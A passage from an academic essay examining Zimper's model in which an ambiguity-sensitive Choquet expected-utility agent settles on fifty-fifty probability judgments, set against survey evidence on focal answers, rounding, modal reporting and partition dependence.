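A critic can object to all the examples above by citing Molavi's result that Bayes' rule alone excludes almost nothing. If an expected-utility agent may believe anything about where its data come from, showing that such an agent can fit the fifty-fifty pattern tells us little.

This seems right as a point about explanation. A swapped-label story that someone invents after seeing the answers explains very little, but it is still a counterexample to the unrestricted form of Zimper's conclusion.

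To answer the descriptive question, we need to restrict the data model. Noor and Yang do this with a model of limited trust, in which the agent mixes the stated process with an alternative. The clerk's listener fits this model for a single report. The listener's trust is one half and the alternative is the swapped labelling, so the chance of a "blue" report is ½θ + ½(1 − θ), which is one half for every θ. But in their model the degree of trust and the alternative stay the same while the stated process varies, so a doubt that exactly cancels one source of information will not cancel others. One of their axioms also rules out an agent who never updates on anything. Distrust of this kind could therefore explain why someone ignores a particular source, but not why an agent stays at one half whatever data arrive.

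Requiring the agent to believe in a stable process is not enough. Noor and Yang cite Fudenberg and Lanzani (2026) on which forecasts are consistent with learning about independent draws with a fixed but unknown chance. A forecast of one half after every history qualifies, because the agent may be certain that the coin is fair.

Molavi suggests asking people about the data as well as about the event. A person's prior over everything in their model, including the signals, determines which posteriors they can reach. Suppose 900 of 1,000 reports have been "blue". The agents below have uniform distributions over any share they are uncertain about. They all give probability one half to the next ball being blue, but their answers to two further questions distinguish most of them.

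| What the agent believes | Next report is "blue" | Next two balls match |
|---|---|---|
| θ is certainly one half | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| The labels may be swapped | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| The reports concern another urn | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| Each draw comes from a new urn | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The first and last agents differ when asked about the share of blue balls in the next urn, because only the first claims to know it. An ignorant agent in Zimper's sense also answers one half to both questions in the table. Unlike those two agents, it assigns probability one half to the next two balls both being blue.

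An experimenter can also intervene directly by revealing a ball. Suppose that after 600 "blue" reports in 1,000, the clerk calls "blue" once more and then holds up the ball, which is blue. The listener now knows that the labels are correct, and its estimate rises from 0.50 to 0.60. Someone who still answers fifty-fifty must have a reason other than uncertainty about the labels. Researchers who survey people about living to seventy-five cannot run such a check, but they can ask whether a fact such as a rise in the number of people diagnosed with a disease makes respondents expect a longer or shorter life.

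## When the announced number is not the estimate

Someone who keeps answering "fifty-fifty" after the clerk has held up the balls may have learned the share of blue but be announcing a different number. Zimper assumes that an expected-utility maximiser announces its Bayesian estimate. This holds in the model because the only consequence of a report is its distance from θ. Savage's theory also allows other consequences, such as the effort of working out an answer or the embarrassment of not having one.

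### Losses that delay learning and losses that prevent it

If the agent cares only about accuracy, changing the penalty for errors mostly changes when its reports respond to the data. The earlier agent who reports the posterior median starts 90 percent sure that θ is exactly one half. If 60 percent of draws are blue, its report stays at one half until about 235 draws, when an agent with the same beliefs and squared loss would already report 0.55. The median then catches up quickly, reaching 0.56 after 250 draws and 0.59 after 300.

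Unequal penalties don't prevent learning either. If the penalty for overstating θ is three times the penalty for understating it by the same amount, the best report is the 25th percentile of the posterior. With a uniform prior and 600 blues in 1,000 draws, that percentile is 0.589. As the posterior narrows around the true share, all its percentiles approach that share.

Suppose instead that the loss ignores small errors, so the agent wins a prize if its report is within 0.15 of the true share. After the same 1,000 draws, a report of one half wins with a probability above 0.999, so the agent has almost no reason to report 0.6 instead. It would still abandon one half if the urn were 90 percent blue, because that report would then almost certainly lose.

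To keep an agent at one half for every urn, the report must serve some purpose besides accuracy. Suppose squared error matters with weight w, and any answer other than "fifty-fifty" costs an effort c. If m is the posterior mean, reporting m instead of one half reduces the expected loss from inaccuracy by w(m − 1/2)². The agent therefore says "fifty-fifty" whenever

w(m − 1/2)² ≤ c.

With w = 1 and c = 0.02, it does so for every estimate between about 0.36 and 0.64. If c is at least w/4, it does so for every estimate. In a survey that pays nothing for accuracy, w may be close to zero, and then even a tiny effort is enough to meet that condition.

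This agent can satisfy all of Savage's axioms, have a prior with full support and learn the share of blue, and still say "fifty-fifty" forever. It shows that an expected-utility maximiser could report like the ignorant agent, but it does not contradict Zimper's formal result, which is about agents who try to report accurately. Offering it a bet large enough to be worth some thought would reveal its real estimate.

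### "Fifty-fifty" as a phrase

Many people who answer "50" seem to be using a figure of speech. In *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, Fischhoff and De Bruin (1999) looked at surveys about fairly unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer, where the answers had a suspicious peak at 50. In their two studies, the peak vanished when respondents used a scale with explicit options instead of coming up with a number. Fischhoff and De Bruin conclude that the open question leads some people to write 50 for "fifty-fifty", meaning they have no idea.

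De Bruin (2000) found in *Verbal and numerical expressions of probability* that these answers were more common among children, less numerate respondents and less educated adults, and for events that people felt less able to control. They were less common when the question was what percentage of a population faces a risk, instead of how likely the risk is to affect one person.

Researchers can also ask people what they meant. Recent waves of the Health and Retirement Study, the survey of older Americans that Ludwig and Zimper used, include a follow-up question for respondents who gave 50 as their chance of reaching a certain age. Respondents choose between saying that the two outcomes are about equally likely and saying that they are "just unsure about the chances". About two-thirds choose "just unsure", according to Hudomiet and Willis (2012), in *Estimating Second Order Probability Beliefs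 from Subjective Survival Data*. Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012), in *Measuring risk perceptions*, asked 1,020 people for their chances of living or dying in the next ten years, and whether each number was a good estimate or they did not know the chances. People were more likely to say they did not know when they had answered 50 than when they had given any other number. The "don't know" answers were also less closely related to people's age, illnesses and visits to specialists.

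These explanations are weaker evidence against Zimper's premise than they may seem. An agent with a uniform prior and no data is also unsure about the chances, and its actual estimate is one half. If it had to choose between "equally likely" and "just unsure", it could reasonably pick either.

The effect of the response scale is harder to reconcile with honest estimates, because a printed scale contains no medical information about breast cancer. The options might still hint at the expected answer, and critics have raised this objection to a scale that magnifies the range below 1 percent. In *Measuring Subjective Probabilities*, Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2018) avoided the problem in an experiment that randomly assigned 5,366 Dutch adults to type a number, click on a plain line from 0 to 100 percent, or click on the line and then refine the answer under a magnifier.

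Across eighteen questions about health and the weather, the share of answers at exactly 50 was 10 percentage points lower when people clicked on the plain line than when they typed a number. Much of this difference arose because the line recorded two decimal places, so a click aimed at the middle could register as 50.31. After rounding to whole percentages, the difference was 4 points. Even that may be too high, since a slightly careless click gives 49 or 51. The answers from the line were at least as closely related to health and behaviour as the typed ones, so the line did not simply replace 50s with noise. Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002), in *What Number is "Fifty-Fifty"?*, also attribute the excess of 50s to the phrase "fifty-fifty", and their comparisons suggest that people who type 50 because they have no number in mind may click anywhere on a line.

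Gouret (2017), in *What can we learn from the fifties?*, tests whether an answer of 50 percent carries information, without relying on people's own explanations. In a survey from 1999 to 2001, Americans considered a $1,000 investment in a mutual fund. They gave the lowest and highest value it might have after a year, and then the chance that it would be worth more than each of four amounts. Someone who gave $600 and $1,100 was first asked about $500. An answer of 50 percent would make little sense, because they had just said the lowest possible value was $600. From large mismatches of this kind, Gouret finds that at least 65 percent of the 50s conveyed no information. The 50s made up at most 70 percent of the uninformative answers, so people without a clear belief often give other numbers too.

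### Rounding and focal answers

A person with a definite estimate may also say 50 by rounding it. *Cognition and Wealth* (Lillard and Willis, 2001) reports that in the 1998 wave of the Health and Retirement Study, 52 percent of the answers to probability questions were 0 or 100 and another 15 percent were 50. Researchers call 0, 50 and 100 focal answers.

In *Tail and Center Rounding of Probabilistic Expectations in the Health and Retirement Study*, Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2018) examined answers to the study's questions from 2002 to 2014. When respondents gave their chance of living to 75 or beyond, 21.9 percent of the answers were 50. The answers 35, 45, 55 and 65 together made up 1 percent, and mid-scale numbers such as 52 or 58 made up about 0.1 percent. About half of the respondents rounded more coarsely in the middle of the scale than near its ends, while about 5 percent did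 the reverse. A respondent whose estimate is 0.55 is therefore very unlikely to say 55.

In 2010 Charles Manski and Francesca Molinari proposed using a person's other answers to judge how coarsely they round. If someone says 50 but elsewhere says 30 and 60, the 50 probably stands for a number between 45 and 55. If they only ever say 0, 50 or 100, it could stand for anything from 25 to 75. Giustinelli and colleagues refine this method, but point out that a pattern of answers cannot show why people round. People may round to keep the answer simple, or to convey that they have only a rough idea.

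Manski and Molinari also asked people in another survey what range they had in mind. About half said their answers were exact, and the rest gave ranges averaging 18 points wide. Hudomiet and Willis note that people who had answered 50 showed no strong tendency to give wider ranges. This counts against treating every 50 as a sign of ignorance.

Kristin Kleinjans and Arthur van Soest (2014) fitted a model that separates people's beliefs from their tendencies to round, give focal answers and refuse to answer, using six questions from the Health and Retirement Study. They found that all three tendencies persist over time. A person may therefore keep answering 50 from one survey wave to the next out of habit, even if their belief has changed.

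Very few people say 50 about everything. In Giustinelli and colleagues' data, the share of answers that were 50 ranged from 33.5 percent, for whether the stock market would rise over the next year, to 2.1 percent, for whether the respondent would receive $2,500 from other people over ten years. In each wave, only 1.9 to 3.9 percent of respondents answered only 0, 50 or 100, with at least one 50. Anyone who answered 50 for every uncertain event, and 0 or 100 for events that seemed settled, would be in this group. Ignorant agents in Zimper's full sense must therefore be rare in this survey, though many respondents answer a particular question as such an agent would.

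### Reporting the most likely value

Under the modal response hypothesis, which Lillard and Willis proposed and Hudomiet and Willis developed, people have Bayesian beliefs but do not report the mean. Someone who doesn't know the chance p of an event has a density over its possible values, and the less they know, the more spread out the density is. Averaging over a density is hard in the middle of an interview, so the person reports the mode, the value at which the density is highest. If the density has no single highest point, the person says 50.

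If the density is Beta(α, β) with both parameters above 1, its mode is

(α − 1)/(α + β − 2).

An agent who starts from a uniform prior and sees s successes and f failures has α = s + 1 and β = f + 1, so the mode is s/(s + f), the observed frequency. After 7 blues in 10 draws, an agent who reports the mode announces 0.70, while an agent with squared loss reports the mean, 0.667. The mode exceeds the mean μ by (2μ − 1)/(α + β − 2), which shrinks to zero as the draws accumulate.

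The focal answers come from more extreme densities. If α is below 1 and β is above 1, the density is highest at 0 and the person says 0. In the opposite case, the person says 100. If both are below 1, the density is U-shaped and the person says 50 in the sense of "God only knows". The model predicts this answer even when the mean is far from one half, as with Beta(0.2, 0.6), whose mean is 0.25.

An expected-utility agent would report the mode if it won a prize only for being almost exactly right. But this does not explain an answer of 50 when the density is U-shaped. To win the prize, the agent would answer near 0 or 100, since values near one half are relatively unlikely. To explain the 50, the model needs the phrase "fifty-fifty" as well as the mode.

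A Bayesian could hold U-shaped beliefs by starting from a U-shaped prior, such as the symmetric Beta(1/2, 1/2). Hudomiet and Willis argue that such beliefs cannot come from Bayesian updating, because nobody can observe a negative number of cases, but that follows only if the agent starts from a uniform prior. Under the modal response hypothesis, an agent with the Beta(1/2, 1/2) prior gives the "God only knows" answer of 50 before any draws. After one blue ball its belief is Beta(3/2, 1/2), and it says 100. After one blue ball and one of another colour it says 50 again, because its belief now peaks there. It says 61 after 6 blues in 10 draws and 60 after 600 in 1,000. For any Beta prior, one ball of each kind raises both parameters above 1, so the agent stops giving the "God only knows" answer once it has seen both outcomes.

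Hudomiet and Willis fitted the modal model to the answers that 13,038 people gave in 2002 about their chances of survival, and compared it with a model in which people report the mean. The modal model accounted much better for the peaks at 0, 50 and 100. It also gave more accurate estimates of low probabilities, judged against actual deaths up to 2010. But Hudomiet and Willis estimated how imprecise people's beliefs are mainly from the focal answers, which makes it hard to distinguish a person with a U-shaped belief from one who rounds coarsely. They accept that models of rounding might predict the focal answers equally well.

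They also estimate that a recent health shock makes people less certain of their chances. More information may not make a belief more precise if it makes the old evidence less relevant, as when someone learns that the urn's contents have changed.

Lillard and Willis offer some evidence that focal answers reflect more than how people express themselves. They found that people who gave fewer of them held a larger share of their wealth in risky assets, and that these assets grew faster. Their explanation assumes that everyone maximises expected utility. When the same unknown chance applies to many gambles, the total payoff is more variable, so people with imprecise beliefs invest more cautiously. Another possible explanation is that people who are good with numbers both avoid focal answers and feel more comfortable owning shares.

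### A noisy view of one's own estimate

People may also have an estimate but not know exactly what it is. In *Cognitive Uncertainty* (2023), the economists Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber measured how unsure people were about what their own best answer was. People who were less sure responded less to the probabilities and gave answers closer to the middle, both in experiments on risky choices and belief updating and in forecasts of economic variables.

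A simple model of this starts with a person whose correct Bayesian estimate is m but who perceives it with random error of variance σ². Before thinking about the problem, the person expects the right answer to lie around some default d, with variance τ². If both distributions are normal, combining them by Bayes' rule gives an average report of

r = λm + (1 − λ)d, where λ = τ²/(τ² + σ²).

Noisier perception makes λ smaller and moves the report closer to the default. With a default of 50 percent and λ = 0.5, someone who has correctly learned that an urn is 60 percent blue reports 55 percent on average.

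In this model a report can stay biased forever, even though the underlying estimate converges. A person who rounds to the nearest 5 percent will typically answer 50 for the 60 percent urn if λ is below one quarter. For a 90 percent blue urn, λ would have to be below one sixteenth. The typical report is exactly one half for every urn only if λ = 0, meaning the person has no access to what they have learned.

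The effect of more data depends on how the data change λ. If a long series is harder to take in, λ may fall and the report may move back towards one half. If the experimenter displays the running percentage of blue, λ should rise. A person who perceives the estimate noisily should report low confidence in the answer, whereas an agent with a dogmatic prior would report complete confidence.

A related finding from choices is likelihood insensitivity, the tendency to treat all chances between the extremes as too much alike. Baillon, Cabantous and Wakker (2012), in *Aggregating Imprecise or Conflicting Beliefs*, describe it as a failure to understand uncertainty, separate from any dislike of ambiguity. In their experiments, two advisers judged the chance of a loss. When both gave only a range, such as 50 to 70 percent, the researchers looked for the known probability that a subject regarded as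 equally bad. They then fitted a line c + sp to these matching probabilities, where p is the midpoint of the range.

The index of insensitivity is 1 − s. Someone who treats the midpoints exactly like known probabilities has s = 1, while someone who treats every range as fifty-fifty has s = 0 and c = 1/2. In the noisy-estimate model s equals λ, so the index measures how strongly the estimate is pulled towards the default. Baillon and colleagues found that people were less sensitive to imprecise ranges than to known probabilities. When the advisers instead gave two conflicting numbers, the same calculation gave the opposite result, apparently because subjects gave extra weight to an adviser who expressed certainty.

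These subjects revealed their attitudes by choosing between prospects, so the phrase "fifty-fifty" cannot explain the result. This supports Zimper, who follows the decision theorist Peter Wakker in treating fifty-fifty judgments as extreme likelihood insensitivity rather than a statistical artefact. But most people are only partly insensitive, and Zimper recognises that insensitivity alone does not explain why they favour 50 over other mid-range numbers.

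### One over the number of options

The default can be a number other than one half. In *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005), Craig Fox and Robert Clemen argue that people start by dividing probability equally among the options, giving each of n options 1/n, and then adjust too little for what they know. Splitting one option into several therefore tends to raise the total probability people give it, even though the event has not changed. Fox and Clemen call this partition dependence and found it in five studies. The bias was smaller among people who knew more about the subject, but even leading experts in decision analysis showed it.

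Zimper asks why people favour 50%, and partition dependence offers a simple explanation. Most survey questions ask whether one event will happen, so there are two options, yes and no. If this explanation is right, the same person should favour 33% when a question lists three options and 25% when it lists four.

Suppose an urn is 60 percent blue, 25 percent red and 15 percent green, and an agent that has learned this reports the midpoint between a default and its estimate. If an experimenter asks about each colour separately, the default is one half each time, and the agent reports 0.55, 0.375 and 0.325, which add up to 1.25. If the experimenter lists all three colours in one question, the default is one third, and the agent reports 0.467, 0.292 and 0.242, which add up to 1. The ignorant agent reports one half for every colour in both cases, because it is defined without reference to the number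 of options in the question.

In this example the agent's estimates are exactly right and add up to 1. Its reports add up to 1.25 only because of the way it turns estimates into answers, so they do not show that its beliefs are non-additive. The additivity argument against expected utility would need evidence from choices between bets, or at least from a question that lists all the colours together.

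### Separating the accounts with a second urn

After 600 blues in 1,000 draws, several of these agents report 50 percent or close to it. They are easier to distinguish after 900 blues. The table gives each agent's report in percent, assuming a uniform prior and a default of one half.

| How the agent reports | 6 blue in 10 | 600 blue in 1,000 | 900 blue in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior mean | 58 | 60 | 90 |
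| Posterior mode | 60 | 60 | 90 |
| Posterior mean, unless an effort of 0.02 outweighs the gain | 50 | 50 | 90 |
| Posterior mean, rounded to 0, 50 or 100 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Halfway between the default and the posterior mean | 54 | 55 | 70 |
| Ignorant agent, once it has settled | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Someone who says "fifty-fifty" only for lack of any idea should also stop after seeing 900 blues in 1,000 draws, because the draws have given them some idea of the urn's contents. People who report in one of these ways imitate the ignorant agent for every urn only in the extreme cases where they find any other answer not worth the effort or have no access to their own estimate. Paying well for accuracy should bring the answers of those avoiding effort into line with the data. It would help those without access to their estimate only if thinking harder gave them a clearer view of what they had learned.

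The agent in Zimper's model reaches one half because it has seen a great deal of data, whereas survey research mostly links fifty-fifty answers to knowing little. Less educated and less numerate people say 50 more often, and people who know more about a subject rely less on an equal split. These comparisons between people do not show how one person's answers change as they see more evidence. But if Zimper's mechanism produced most of the 50s in surveys, we would expect many of them on subjects where respondents have a lot of evidence.

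## A Choquet expected-utility model of fifty-fifty judgments

Zimper shows that an agent who sees every ball, understands the draws and wants to be accurate can still settle on a probability judgment of exactly one half if its beliefs need not be additive. The argument for giving up additivity starts with some choices between bets.

### Ellsberg's bets

In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Daniel Ellsberg described an urn that holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone will draw one ball. You first choose between a bet on red and a bet on black, each paying $100 or nothing, and then between a bet on "red or yellow" and a bet on "black or yellow".

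Ellsberg reported that people very often prefer red in the first choice and "black or yellow" in the second. Both times they choose the bet whose chance of winning they know, which is one third for red and two thirds for "black or yellow". No additive probability fits both choices. The first implies that red is more probable than black. The second implies that "red or yellow" is less probable than "black or yellow", and subtracting the probability of yellow from both sides leaves red less probable than black. The second pair of bets is the first pair with a prize for yellow added to each, so the reversal violates the sure-thing principle. Some people changed their minds when they saw the conflict, but many, including Savage by Ellsberg's account, stood by their choices.

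Ellsberg's explanation was that people care about the ambiguity of their information as well as about probabilities. Ambiguity in this sense depends on how much information there is, what type it is, how reliable it is and whether it agrees. Ellsberg proposed that people score each bet by

ρ × (expected payoff on the best estimate) + (1 − ρ) × (lowest expected payoff that seems reasonable),

where ρ is their confidence in the estimate. Suppose the prize is worth 6 units of utility, the best estimate is one third for each colour, and ρ is 1/4. Red then scores 2 and black 0.5, while "red or yellow" scores 2.5 and "black or yellow" 4, which matches the common choices.

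### Beliefs that need not add up

Choquet expected utility represents such choices with a capacity. A capacity ν assigns each event a number between 0 and 1, with 0 for the impossible event and 1 for the certain one. An event's number is never smaller than that of any event it contains, but the capacity need not be additive. Dividing Ellsberg's scores by 6 gives a capacity of 1/3 for red, 1/12 for black, 5/12 for "red or yellow" and 2/3 for "black or yellow". Yellow also gets 1/12, so the capacities of black and yellow add up to 1/6, which is less than the 2/3 for "black or yellow".

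Unlike an ordinary expectation, the Choquet integral, which takes its name from the French mathematician Gustave Choquet, ranks the outcomes first. Suppose an act yields w₁ on the event B₁, w₂ on B₂ and so on down to wₘ, from best to worst. Its value is the sum over i of

wᵢ × [ν(B₁ or … or Bᵢ) − ν(B₁ or … or Bᵢ₋₁)].

The weight on an outcome is the amount by which the capacity grows when we add that outcome's event to the events with better outcomes. If ν is additive, the weight is the event's probability.

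A bet pays 6 on red, 3 on black and 0 on yellow. The weight on 6 is 1/3. "Red or black" has a capacity of 5/12, so the weight on 3 is 5/12 − 1/3 = 1/12, and the weight on 0 is the remaining 7/12. The bet's value is 2.25. If we swap the payoffs on black and yellow, the weight on black rises from 1/12 to 7/12, because black then brings the worst outcome. An event's weight therefore depends on how its outcome ranks within the act, which is how the theory can accommodate Ellsberg's choices.

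Zimper's agent maximises the Choquet expectation of its utility. Itzhak Gilboa published axioms for this theory in 1987. They are the counterpart of Savage's axioms for expected utility, with a single capacity in place of the probability measure.

### Extra weight on the best and worst cases

A capacity may need a separate number for every event, which is too many for a model of learning. Zimper therefore uses a simple kind that Chateauneuf, Eichberger and Grant (2003), in *Choice under Uncertainty with the Best and Worst in Mind*, called neo-additive. For any event B that is neither impossible nor certain,

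ν(B) = δλ + (1 − δ)μ(B).

Here μ is an ordinary probability measure, δ is the degree of ambiguity and λ is the degree of optimism, both between 0 and 1. If δ is zero, the agent is an expected-utility maximiser.

In the Choquet integral, the constant δλ cancels from the weight of every outcome between the best and the worst, which leaves (1 − δ)μ(Bᵢ). The best outcome gets an additional δλ and the worst an additional δ(1 − λ). The value of an act is therefore

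δ × [λ × best + (1 − λ) × worst] + (1 − δ) × (ordinary expectation under μ).

With δ = 0.2 and λ = 0.5, a lottery ticket with a 1 percent chance of winning 100 is worth 10 + 0.8 = 10.8 units, although its ordinary expectation is 1. Chateauneuf and colleagues wanted to describe people who bet on unlikely prizes but also refuse small risks, and they did so by giving extra weight to both the best and worst outcomes.

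Neo-additive beliefs do not, however, explain Ellsberg's choices among the four bets. All four have the same best and worst outcomes, so ambiguity adds the same amount to the value of each, and the agent ranks them by their expected utility under μ. Ellsberg had already rejected a simple average of the best and worst cases for this reason. Zimper's formal model can reproduce the choices only because it treats each colour separately, so that δ can be zero for red and positive for black. The choices then follow if λ is below one third.

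A neo-additive agent does violate the sure-thing principle when changing a shared outcome removes a best or worst case. Suppose the agent is indifferent between 50 units and an even gamble on 100 or nothing, when other events would bring 100 or nothing whichever it chose. If those other events bring 50 instead, the first option becomes a certain 50, while the second still has extremes of 100 and nothing. An agent with λ below one half now strictly prefers the certain 50. Ellsberg's choices are thus good evidence against additive beliefs but weak evidence for neo-additive ones in particular. The experiments that Chateauneuf and colleagues cite, in which people give too much weight to probabilities near 0 and too little to probabilities near 1, are better evidence for neo-additive beliefs.

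### Updating on improbable data

Savage's case for Bayes' rule relied on the sure-thing principle. Without that principle, once the agent learns I, its preference can depend on what would have happened otherwise, so the theory needs a rule about the states that the data exclude.

Zimper uses the Generalised Bayesian update rule. Suppose an agent that has learned I is indifferent between an act f and a certain payoff x. The rule requires that, before learning anything, it was indifferent between x for certain and an act that yields f if I occurs and x if it does not. Write b and w for the best and worst payoffs of f on I, measured in utility. For a neo-additive agent, the rule then says

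δ[λb + (1 − λ)w] + (1 − δ)[μ(I)E(f | I) + (1 − μ(I))x] = x.

Solving for x gives

x = δ′[λb + (1 − λ)w] + (1 − δ′)E(f | I), where δ′ = δ / (δ + (1 − δ)μ(I)).

The agent updates μ by Bayes' rule, keeps λ and replaces δ with δ′, so its beliefs are still neo-additive. *Comparing three ways to update Choquet beliefs* (Eichberger, Grant and Kelsey, 2010) shows that the other two rules it examines make the agent either fully optimistic or fully pessimistic. Conversely, *Neo-additive capacities and updating* (Eichberger, Grant and Lefort, 2009) shows that the indifference condition holds for every act only if the agent's capacity is neo-additive or of a slightly more general form.

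Unless the agent was already sure of I, δ′ is greater than δ. The equation shows why. Before the data arrive, the best and worst cases of f have a total weight of δ however improbable I is, while the ordinary expectation of f has a weight proportional to μ(I). Once I occurs, the extremes therefore have a larger share of the total. In terms of odds,

δ′/(1 − δ′) = [δ/(1 − δ)] × [1/μ(I)].

Bayes' rule would give the same formula for two hypotheses, one that gave the data probability μ(I) and another that gave them probability one. But no probability distribution can give probability one to every possible sample, as the second hypothesis would have to. A real alternative to μ, such as the hypothesis that a fair coin decides each colour, has to divide its probability among the possible sequences. Its weight therefore rises relative to μ's only when it gives the data a higher probability than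 μ does, whereas the weight on the ambiguous part of a neo-additive belief rises whatever the data are.

Over a long series of draws, δ′ approaches one whatever colours turn up, because μ(I) approaches zero. For any θ between 0 and 1, a particular sequence of n results has a probability of at most the larger of θⁿ and (1 − θ)ⁿ. Both go to zero as n grows, and so does their average over the prior.

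### Why the report sticks at one half

Under squared loss, the best case for a report x is that θ equals x, which makes the error zero whatever x is, so the best case doesn't affect the choice. The worst case is that θ lies at whichever end of the range is further from x. The error is then close to 1 − x if x is below one half and close to x if x is above it. Writing m for the posterior mean under μ and v for the posterior variance, the agent minimises

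δ′(1 − λ) × [the larger of x and 1 − x]² + (1 − δ′)[(x − m)² + v].

The first term has a kink at one half. Just below that point, raising x reduces the worst-case error, while just above it, raising x increases the error. The slope of the squared worst-case error jumps from −1 to +1. The rest of the expression is smooth, with a slope of (1 − δ′)(1 − 2m) at one half. One half is therefore the best report exactly when this slope is too small to overcome the kink:

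(1 − δ′)|2m − 1| ≤ δ′(1 − λ).

By the formula for the odds, this is the same as

μ(I) × |2m − 1| ≤ (1 − λ)δ/(1 − δ).

If the condition fails and m is above one half, the agent reports

(1 − δ′)m / (1 − δ′λ),

which is lower than m unless λ is one, because the agent is guarding against a θ near zero. If m is below one half, the agent raises its report in the same way.

Zimper's lemma gives the corresponding solution for any utility that is smooth, decreases as the error grows and penalises large errors more than proportionally. It distinguishes four cases, but one can never arise because it requires a separate local optimum on each side of one half, and the agent's objective has a single peak.

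By the theorem, for any δ above zero and any λ below one, there is a finite sample size from which the agent always reports exactly one half. With squared loss, this follows from the last condition, because the right-hand side is a fixed positive number, while on the left |2m − 1| is below one and μ(I) goes to zero. The result holds for every sequence and doesn't rely on a law of large numbers. The theorem excludes λ = 1 because a fully optimistic agent gives the worst case no weight. Under squared loss, such an agent reports m however large its δ, so it learns the share of blue balls as well as an expected-utility maximiser does.

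A report of 0.5 minimises the largest possible error. It can't be wrong by more than 0.5, while a report of 0.6 could be wrong by almost 0.6. As δ′ approaches one, the agent reports as if a malevolent opponent, as Zimper puts it, would hear the number and then choose the θ furthest from it.

This reasoning leads the agent to report the middle of whatever range it considers possible. If it were certain that blue fills less than 40 percent of the urn, it would report 20 percent. Zimper's model can therefore explain an answer of 50 percent about a rare disease only if the respondent considers a chance close to 100 percent possible.

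If the agent answers a separate question about each of three colours, a single neo-additive capacity over the composition of the urn leads it to say one half for blue, for red and for green, since each share could be anywhere between 0 and 1. No additive prior can produce these answers. If the agent instead announces all three numbers together and minimises the sum of the squared errors, the worst case is an urn filled almost entirely with one colour, and the agent settles on one third for each. Splitting probability equally among the listed options would also give one half in the first case and one third in the second.

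The announced number can also differ from the agent's willingness to bet. In 2011 Zimper treated the estimate as the Choquet expectation of θ itself rather than as a chosen report, and under the same update rule that expectation approaches λ. An agent with λ = 0.3 will eventually value a bet on blue and a bet on not blue at about 30 percent of the prize each, while announcing one half for both. Offering both bets would distinguish this agent from one who is certain that θ is one half.

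### Ten draws from the urn

To see how quickly the report can change, take an agent with δ = 0.01, λ = 0.5, a uniform prior and squared loss. Its beliefs are 99 percent ordinary probability. With this prior, a particular sequence of n results that contains k blues has probability

μ(I) = k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)!.

The table follows Zimper's published formulas through ten draws, in which the third, sixth and ninth balls are not blue and the rest are.

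| Draws | Blue so far | Probability of the sequence | Ambiguity δ′ | Ordinary estimate | Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 0.02 | 0.667 | 0.660 |
| 3 | 2 | 1/12 | 0.11 | 0.600 | 0.566 |
| 5 | 4 | 1/30 | 0.23 | 0.714 | 0.620 |
| 6 | 4 | 1/105 | 0.51 | 0.625 | 0.500 |
| 10 | 7 | 1/1,320 | 0.93 | 0.667 | 0.500 |

The agent behaves much like a cautious Bayesian for the first five draws. At the sixth, its probability judgment returns to one half and stays there. After ten draws, the sequence has a probability of about 0.00076, and δ′ has risen from 0.01 to 0.93.

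A much smaller initial δ delays this only slightly, because the probability of a mixed sequence falls exponentially. An agent whose δ is one in a million also reports one half after 14 blues in 20 draws, since any particular sequence of that kind has probability 1/813,960.

An unbroken run of blue takes longer to produce a fifty-fifty report, because under a uniform prior it is one of the two most probable sequences of its length. With δ = 0.01, the report climbs to 0.87 after 13 blue balls in a row, then falls to 0.78 after 50 and 0.66 after 100. From the 195th ball onwards, the agent reports fifty-fifty.

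### One sample, two descriptions

The information from ten draws could also be just the total, "seven of the ten were blue". Zimper's 2011 paper uses the probability of this event. There are 120 orders in which seven blues and three others can appear, each with probability 1/1,320, so the total has probability 120/1,320 = 1/11. The updated ambiguity is then

δ′ = 0.01/(0.01 + 0.99/11) = 0.10,

and the report is 0.9 × 0.667/0.95, or about 0.63. The agent who updates on the ordered sequence reports 0.50.

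The two descriptions are equivalent for an expected-utility maximiser. The factor of 120 multiplies the likelihood of every θ equally, so it cancels from Bayes' rule, and both descriptions give an estimate of 0.667. In the neo-additive model the factor still cancels from the updated μ, but not from δ′, which depends on the probability of the data as a whole. Learning the order of the colours therefore makes the agent far less confident in its estimate, even though the order carries no information about θ.

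The total is arguably the right description of the draws, because the agent regards their order as irrelevant. The theorem still holds, since 1/(n + 1) also goes to zero, but if 70 percent of the draws are blue, an agent who updates on the total settles on one half after about 80 draws instead of within the first ten. The agent must also read the total only once, at the end, because updating its count after every draw would reveal the order too. The 2011 paper assumes that the agent observes each result in turn.

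The agent might learn even less than the total. Suppose it learns only that most of 1,001 draws were blue. Under the uniform prior this has probability one half, so δ′ is only 0.02 and the agent reports 0.74. If it had seen all 1,001 results, it would report 0.50, whatever they were. The theorem therefore depends on the agent taking in detailed data. Someone who remembers only that most people they know lived past seventy-five has learned something that was never very improbable, so under the model they have no strong reason to say fifty-fifty.

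Irrelevant facts also change the agent's report. Suppose the agent learns that seven of ten balls were blue, and also learns the results of three tosses of a fair coin in another room. If its state space includes the tosses, they make the combined information eight times less probable, and its report about the urn falls from 0.63 to 0.50. It is hard to see why the tosses should affect the report. A theorist could leave them out of the state space, but then the agent's answer would depend on the choice of model.

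An experimenter could easily test this oddity by showing one group the ten results in order and telling another group only the total. If people resembled this agent, the first group would tend to say 50 percent and the second about 63 percent. Similar answers from the two groups would be evidence against the update rule, the neo-additive form or the assumption that people notice the order.

### Ignorance from too much evidence

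Zimper acknowledges that under this rule "more and more sample information will increase the ambiguity parameter", so the agent says fifty-fifty because of the data it has rather than because it lacks data.

In the 2011 paper, Zimper defends this by appeal to surprise, arguing that improbable information should make an agent less confident in its probabilities. Any large sample is information that the agent considered very improbable beforehand. The principle makes sense when the data are improbable compared with other possible outcomes. Someone who expected a fair coin and sees 600 heads in 1,000 tosses should begin to doubt the coin. But the formula uses the absolute probability of the data, which is low for every long sequence, including those that fit the agent's expectations perfectly. The agent knows before the first draw that its ambiguity will rise whatever it sees, so the rise should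 not surprise it.

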